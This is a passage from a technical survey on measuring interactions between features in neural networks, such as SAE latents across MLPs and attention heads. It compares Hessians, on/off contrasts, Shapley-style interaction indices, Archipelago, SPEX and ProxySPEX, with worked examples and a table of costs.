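Computing the mixed derivatives across one MLP takes little enough compute that limited compute probably doesn't explain this gap. A useful first study would compare these derivatives with the effects of removing pairs of latents, since nobody yet knows how well they agree.

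### Where second derivatives fall short

A second-order prediction can fail when an output depends on a conjunction of three features. For x₁x₂x₃ with all three inputs at 1, every slope and every mixed derivative is 1. If all three inputs are set to 0, the slopes contribute a drop of 3 and the three pairs add back 3, so the second-order prediction is no change. The output actually drops by 1, and only the third derivative accounts for this. With 32 active input latents and 32 active output latents, there are 158,720 third derivatives per token for distinct input triples, and conjunctions of four features would also require fourth derivatives.

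The Hessian can be misleading even for two features when the threshold is far from the input. An example is an AND unit with larger weights, GELU(5x₁ + 5x₂ − 7.5). With both inputs on, the neuron receives 2.5, where the GELU curves slightly downwards. The mixed derivative there is −1.86, which suggests that the inputs partly substitute for each other. But the on/off interaction is +2.52, because the output is almost zero unless both inputs are on. The Hessian therefore has the wrong sign, even though it is calculated accurately.

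*Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports that an interaction in DNABERT-2, a language model for DNA, similarly depends on the size of the change. The interaction between two hidden units in the model's gated MLPs was 2.01 when both were fully ablated but only 0.053 when both were partially suppressed at a strength of 0.5. Halving both changes would have reduced a purely second-order interaction to a quarter, about 0.50. A measurement based on small steps would have missed most of this interaction.

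Attention has the same problem when the softmax saturates. In the earlier two-token example, the attention weight fell by 0.88, but the slope predicted a fall of 0.02. Adding the second-order term raises the prediction only to 0.10, because the second derivative is also tiny on the flat part of the curve. Taking several steps along the patch, as Zhang and Wang do, would eventually reach the steep part.

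Normalization makes features interact even when they feed different neurons, because it divides every feature's contribution by the overall size of the activations. Suppose two features in perpendicular directions have sizes 3 and 4. Scaling their combined vector to length 1 reduces the 3 to 0.6. If the 4 rises to 6, the 3 is reduced to about 0.45 instead. The closed forms for an MLP leave this out, as does any method that freezes the normalization. A Hessian-vector product through the whole network includes attention and normalization, but it combines their effects with those of every other step, so it doesn't show which step made the features interact.

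## Measuring interactions by switching features on and off

A Hessian can miss an interaction, or even give it the wrong sign, when a threshold lies some distance from the input. A more direct measure is the on/off interaction, which takes four runs for two features i and j:

f(both) − f(only i) − f(only j) + f(neither)

A feature is "on" at its actual value and "off" at its baseline. This four-run contrast is again +0.5 for the AND unit and −1 for the OR unit. A positive contrast means the features reinforce each other, and a negative one means they substitute for each other or one blocks the other.

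The contrast needs no derivatives, and across a single MLP it takes little computation. In the earlier example of an MLP with 4,096 neurons and 32 active latents on each side, the contrasts for all 496 pairs of input latents take about 69 million multiplications per token, compared with about 65 million for the mixed derivatives.

### What counts as off

For an SAE latent, "off" usually means zero, but a researcher could also use the latent's average or its value on another token. The table shows how the contrast changes for the three small functions used earlier, with both inputs at 1.

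| Function | Baseline 0 | Baseline 0.5 | Baseline 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| OR unit | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate x₁x₂ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

With a baseline of 0.75, the AND unit's neuron never falls below its threshold, so its output changes linearly. The OR unit's output is already 1 when both inputs are 0.5. Each contrast is correct for the change it describes, so anyone reporting one should state the baseline.

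*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that the baseline also matters for real latents. It compares the effects of ablating latents with the output of a probe, a classifier applied to the activations at the final token. In 213 of the 548 cases with a non-negligible attribution, the latent never fired at that token. Setting such a latent to its mean changes the probe's input, while setting it to zero does not.

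A more realistic option is to replace a removed feature with values that are plausible given the features that remain, but this can create interactions that the function does not contain. Suppose f = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, both 1 half the time and both 0 otherwise. When both features are on, the output is 1. Removing only one of them leaves the output at 1, because the plausible replacement value is also 1. Removing both gives an average output of 0.5. The contrast is then 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which looks like redundancy even though f does not depend on x₂.

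Drawing the replacement values independently of the remaining features gives the correct contrast of 0 but produces combinations that never occur in the data. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) finds the same trade-off for the Shapley–Taylor index, described below. The index is guaranteed to give zero to features the function ignores only if the replacement values don't depend on the remaining features.

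### Averaging over the other features

The contrast also depends on its context, meaning which other features are on. In the earlier example, a unit outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are on. When the third input is off, the other two form an AND gate with a contrast of +1, and when it is on, they form an OR gate with a contrast of −1.

An interaction index combines the contrasts from all contexts into one number. Write c(T) for the contrast between i and j when the features in the set T are on and all the others are off. With n features in total and t of them in T, three common indices for a pair are:

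Shapley interaction: Σ c(T) × t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!

Shapley–Taylor: Σ c(T) × 2 t! (n − t − 1)! / n!

Faith-Shap: Σ c(T) × 6 (t + 1)! (n − t − 1)! / (n + 1)!

The last two formulas apply when the explanation includes no interactions among more than two features. All three indices are linear in f, treat interchangeable features alike, and give zero to any pair that includes an irrelevant feature.

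The Shapley interaction index comes from game theory, where Owen proposed it for pairs of players and Grabisch and Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999. For a pair of features i and j, it equals the Shapley value of i when j is always on minus the Shapley value of i when j is always off. Its values do not generally add up to the total change in the output.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines an index whose values add up to f(all on) − f(all off). The user chooses a maximum group size, k. The index assigns the effect of a conjunction of more than k features only to groups of exactly k. When k is 2, a single feature's value is the effect of switching it on while all other features are off.

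*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) defines its index by a regression. It finds the sum of single-feature and pair terms that best fits the outputs for all subsets of features, under a particular weighting, while matching the output exactly when all features are on and when all are off. The index's values therefore also add up to the total change in output between those two cases.

The formulas weight contexts very differently. The table shows the share of total weight each formula gives to contexts of three sizes when there are 32 features.

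| Index | None of the other 30 on | 15 on | All 30 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Shapley–Taylor | 6.3% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Faith-Shap | 0.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |

If the 32 features are the active latents on a token, only the last column describes removing two of them from the real input. None of the indices gives this context much weight, so a researcher interested in that intervention should use the contrast for this context directly.

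The weighting of contexts can change the sign of an interaction score. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. A person alone earns nothing, and a larger group earns 1 for each member minus 0.1 for each pair. The contrast for any two people is 1.9 when nobody else is working and −0.1 when several others are. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Shapley–Taylor gives +0.1 because it puts the most weight on the case where nobody else is working.

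Dhamdhere and colleagues use majority functions to argue for their Shapley–Taylor index. With three inputs, the contrasts of +1 and −1 cancel, so the Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero, whereas Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3. By its formula, Faith-Shap also gives the pairs zero, and gives each input 1/3. Each paper's example suits its own index. When contrasts vary this much, it's more informative to report them separately for contexts with few, about half and all of the other features on.

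### A conjunction of three features

The made-up unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5) outputs 0.5 when all three inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The contrast for any pair is 0 with the third input off and 0.5 with it on. The Shapley interaction index averages these two values, while Shapley–Taylor gives the first a weight of 2/3 and the second a weight of 1/3.

| Index, up to pairs | Each single input | Each pair | Total |
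|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | not included | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/12 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

For a conjunction of three features, the Shapley interaction values for the pairs add up to 1.5 times the true output. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that for a conjunction of n features, the pair values add up to n/2 times the output.

Faith-Shap gives the pairs the same values, but its negative values for single inputs bring the total back to 0.5. These negative values improve the fit, even though no input ever lowers the output. The true output is 0 with one or two inputs on. The Faith-Shap terms add up to −1/12 with one input on and 1/12 with two. The Shapley–Taylor terms add up to 0 and 1/6, and their total squared error is twice as large.

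All three indices spread a three-way effect over pairs, so their pair values don't show whether any pair interacts on its own. For example, (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃)/6 has exactly the same Shapley–Taylor values as the conjunction but no three-way interaction. To tell them apart, one can extend the contrast to eight runs:

f(all three) − (sum of f over the three pairs) + (sum of f over the three single inputs) − f(none)

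This gives 0.5 for the conjunction and 0 for the sum of products. With 32 latents, there are 4,960 triples to test.

### Reducing the number of runs

Computing any of these indices exactly requires the output for every subset of features. For 32 latents, that is 2³², or about 4.3 billion, runs. For the MLP described above, these runs would take about 560 trillion multiplications per token, which is feasible for a few tokens but not for a dataset. Running the rest of a language model that many times is infeasible.

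The simplest remedy is to sample contexts at random. If a pair's contrast has a standard deviation of 1 across contexts, averaging over 100 random contexts estimates its mean to within about 0.1. This takes 400 runs, four per context, so doing it separately for 496 pairs would take almost 200,000. A regression like Faith-Shap's needs fewer runs because every run provides information about every pair.

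Another option is to analyze only the influential features. For text models, Dhamdhere and colleagues used integrated gradients to choose a few influential words and computed exact indices only for those. Choosing features by their slope at the input would be riskier, because it would discard both inputs to the OR unit.

*How does this interaction affect me?* introduces Archipelago, a framework whose detector computes each pair's contrast only twice, once with all other features on and once with all of them off. This takes 1,058 runs for 32 latents. The detector divides each contrast by the sizes of the changes in the two features, squares it, and averages the two results. Squaring prevents contrasts of opposite sign from cancelling, so each pair in the three-input majority unit scores 1 rather than 0, but it also removes the sign.

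Testing a pair in only two contexts can miss an interaction that requires some of the other features to be on and others off. In x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄), features 1 and 2 interact only when feature 3 is on and feature 4 is off, so both contrasts for this pair are zero. Archipelago still recovers the group, because features 1, 2 and 3 each interact with feature 4 when the others are on, and it merges overlapping pairs into larger sets. However, merging would also put the three features in x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ into one group, although they have no three-way interaction. If most of the latents active on a token interact weakly, merging could put them all into one set.

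Archipelago also measures the strength of an interaction separately from the features' joint effect. In a negative film review, the words "bad" and "awful" have a positive contrast, like the negative adjectives that Integrated Hessians picked out, but together they make the prediction more negative. Archipelago therefore scores a group by switching on only that group and measuring the total change from the baseline. Recent papers still use Archipelago for comparison, including *H-Sets* (2026), which uses Hessians to find interacting groups in image classifiers.

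### Searching for a few strong interactions

Archipelago limits the number of contexts. Two newer methods instead assume that only a few interactions are large. Both write the output as

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

where S is the set of features that are on and the sum runs over every possible set T. This is a Fourier transform for functions of on/off variables. Each term changes sign whenever a feature in T is switched. For a pair, F(T) is a quarter of the average four-run contrast, with every combination of the other features counted equally. If nearly all the coefficients F(T) are close to zero, far fewer than 2ⁿ runs can be enough to find the rest.

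Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, find the large coefficients in three steps:

1. Choose the subsets so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins and the runs reveal the sum of each bin. Since few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the runs with certain features flipped. The resulting changes of sign show which features belong to the large coefficient in a bin. The flips follow an error-correcting code, so noise in a few measurements does little harm.
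3. Do this with three different ways of assigning coefficients to bins. A coefficient found in one set of bins can be subtracted from the others, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin.

With their settings, n features require roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n runs, where 5 is the approximate maximum size of an interaction. That is about 19,000 runs for 32 features and 38,000 for 1,000. Earlier software for interaction indices stopped at around 20 features.

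Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three language datasets by removing words or sentences from the input. They measured accuracy by how much of the variance in the model's output the coefficients explained on 10,000 new random subsets. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods that score each feature separately. Questions in the HotpotQA dataset require combining facts from several sentences, which people have marked as necessary. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than the other indices did. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between exactly the three marked sentences.

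*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions how much this agreement shows. The human annotations only list the relevant items, while SPEX reports how items combine, so the comparison tests whether SPEX finds the right items rather than the right combinations. The paper also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by using a second pattern. When a set of several features has a large coefficient, the smaller sets made by removing one feature usually have large coefficients too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, this was true of more than 80% of those smaller sets on average. The method runs the model on random subsets, trains gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. About 200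 coefficients were enough to match the full set of trees.

The hierarchy doesn't necessarily mean that the model computes the smaller interactions separately, because a single conjunction can produce the whole pattern. The three-way conjunction above contains no effect of any single input or pair alone, yet its Fourier coefficients for the single inputs, the pairs and the triple are all the same size, 0.0625.

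ProxySPEX uses α × n log₂ n runs, with α between 2 and 8, which is 320 to 1,280 runs for 32 features. On the sentiment and captioning tasks, it matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. Across four datasets, it was 15% to 25% more accurate than a sparse linear fit. The trees do worse when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical, as in an exclusive-or of several features, which has no smaller interactions to guide the search. It's therefore important to check the trees' predictions on subsets left out of training before interpreting their coefficients.

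One set of coefficients can be converted into any of the indices above, so a researcher can choose the index after running the model.

### Attention heads and SAE latents

Most tests of these methods remove words or image patches, but the same arithmetic also works for internal units. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, taking three layers at a time. They switched heads off by setting their outputs to zero and measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. Using the results to decide which heads to remove left the model more accurate than using a sparse linear fit or the best of 5,000 random choices, which suggests that the interactions hold useful information.

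They also found that interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for a larger share of the variation in deeper layers. Heads in one layer run in parallel, so their interactions must arise later, for example in an MLP or in the final choice of answer. Some of the measured interaction may come from using accuracy as the metric. If removing either of two heads slightly lowers the correct answer's score, but another answer wins only when both are gone, there will be an interaction in accuracy even though the effects on the score add. Repeating the experiment with the difference between the answers' logits instead of accuracy would help separate this effect from interactions within the model.

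*MinShap* (2026) defines switching off SAE latents as encoding the activations, setting the unwanted latents to zero, decoding the rest, and continuing to run the model. This also replaces the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which is not exact. To keep the reconstruction error from affecting the comparison, one can compute it once with all latents on and add it back in every run.

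*MinShap* assumes that latents combine almost additively, so a latent that adds nothing to a small set of latents should add nothing to a larger set, apart from occasional interactions. An AND unit breaks this assumption because one input adds nothing unless the other is on. Methods that rely on the assumption could therefore discard the latents that take part in conjunctions.

Ma and colleagues measure how far SAE latents depart from additivity. They keep random subsets of latents, record the model's response, and fit the best approximation that uses groups of at most r latents. Their measure, SAR_r, is the share of variance this approximation leaves unexplained. If each latent is kept at random, independently of the others, SAR_r is exactly the share of variance due to interactions among more than r latents. The table shows SAR_r for made-up functions whose inputs are each on half the time.

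| Function | SAR₁ | SAR₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 0% | 0% |
| AND unit or OR unit | 33% | 0% |
| (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃)/6 | 20% | 0% |
| Three-way conjunction | 57% | 14% |
| At least two of three | 25% | 25% |

SAR₂ separates the three-way conjunction from the sum of products, which Shapley–Taylor values for pairs could not do. It also shows that the majority unit's interaction is entirely three-way when averaged over all subsets. SAR doesn't identify which latents interact or whether they reinforce each other, so it works best as a first test of whether interactions are worth searching for.

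### Models that learn how features combine

Instead of testing each pair, one can train a model that includes products of features. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict what the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The second model has a linear part and a part built from products of latents. The product part relies on the identity

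½ [(Σ vᵢsᵢ)² − Σ (vᵢsᵢ)²] = Σ vᵢvⱼsᵢsⱼ, summed over all pairs

where sᵢ is a latent's activation, vᵢ is a learned vector, and multiplication is elementwise. There are 1.25 billion pairs of latents, but with 300 numbers per latent, the model needs only 15 million parameters to give every pair a weight.

The second model reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, but 95.5% of its correction came from the linear part. Training everything together reduced the error by 41%. Claflin also measured how much the reconstruction distorted the language model's predictions. The linear part alone reduced this distortion by 50.9%, the product part alone by 8.6%, and the two together by 51.9%, so adding products to the linear part gained only one percentage point. The improvement mainly shows that the original SAE left out information a linear map could recover, and gives little evidence of interactions.

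Claflin ran a more direct test with four kinds of words: formal and emotional, formal and neutral, casual and emotional, and casual and neutral. Claflin changed the activation of one learned combination and measured the effect on the scores for each kind. The effects were not additive across formality and emotion (p = 0.027). The result needs replication because Claflin chose this combination from 7,500 for having the strongest response to the experimental texts. The combinations were also hard to interpret, since their strongest examples were often punctuation marks or words such as "that".

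*PolySAE*, which builds products of latents into the SAE's decoder, provides some evidence that learned interactions reflect more than which latents occur together. The strength of its pairwise terms had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the latents were active together. But neither model covers what an MLP does with the latents. Finding that out still requires switching the input latents on and off and rerunning the MLP.

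### Unnatural activations and missing mechanisms

A common objection is that switching features off creates activations that the network never produces in practice. The random subsets in ProxySPEX keep each feature with probability one half. With 32 features, more than 99% of subsets keep between 9 and 23, so almost none are close to the original input. An interaction found this way may reflect how the network responds to damaged activations.

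One option is to keep more of the features on. The regression that Tsai and colleagues use can weight subsets differently, and they prove that irrelevant features still get zero if each feature is present independently with a fixed probability. With a probability of 0.9, a typical subset removes only about three of 32 latents. The values may no longer add up to the total change in the output, but they better describe the network near the real input. Another option is to take the replacement values from another token, as in the earlier tests of joint changes, although the combinations may still be unnatural.

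Another objection is that a contrast shows that features interact but not how. Butler and colleagues accept this limit, and see finding which combinations matter as a step before studying the mechanism. They also concede that interactions are harder for people to interpret than scores for single features.

Across an MLP, the same four runs identify both the interacting latents and the neurons responsible. The second matrix is linear, so the contrast for an output latent, measured before its threshold, is the sum of the neurons' contrasts, each multiplied by the neuron's weight to that latent. In the OR unit, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has a contrast of 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a contrast of 1 and an output weight of −1, so it accounts for the entire interaction of −1. An effect that passes through several layers has no equally simple breakdown.

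### Choosing a measure

The table lists the computation needed per token, with 32 active latents unless otherwise noted. The MLP figures are for 4,096 neurons and 32 output latents, and exclude the one-time computation needed to combine the MLP's weights with the SAEs' weights.

| Case | Measure | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth MLP, small changes | Mixed second derivatives | 65 million multiplications |
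| ReLU MLP, or removing latents from any standard MLP | Four-run contrasts in one context | 69 million multiplications |
| Gated MLP | Four-run contrasts in one context | 71 million multiplications |
| Bilinear MLP | Table of pairwise weights | None per token once computed |
| Effect on the model's final output, pairs only | Archipelago's two contexts | 1,058 runs |
| Effect on the final output, including larger groups | ProxySPEX | 320 to 1,280 runs |
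| Up to about 20 features, exact index | All subsets | 1 million runs for 20 features |
| 500 features | ProxySPEX | 9,000 to 36,000 runs |
| 500 features, interactions not hierarchical | SPEX | 34,000 runs |

For a smooth MLP, derivatives and contrasts take almost the same amount of compute, so it makes sense to compute both. If they disagree, the interaction changes between the input and the baseline, and testing a few intermediate values will show where. For a ReLU MLP, only the contrasts are useful, because the mixed derivatives are zero almost everywhere. For a gated MLP, both measures capture the product of the two sides, but the derivatives may miss the effect of a gate opening or closing, which the contrasts include.

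The first context to test should have all the other active latents on, because this describes the real input. Adding the opposite context, with the others off, doubles the number of runs but can reveal a third feature that controls the interaction. For 32 latents, ProxySPEX needs fewer runs than Archipelago except at its highest setting, where it needs slightly more. ProxySPEX can also find larger groups, but its results depend on how well the trees fit. Archipelago's contrasts are exact for the two contexts it tests, so they are a useful check on the strongest pairs ProxySPEX finds.
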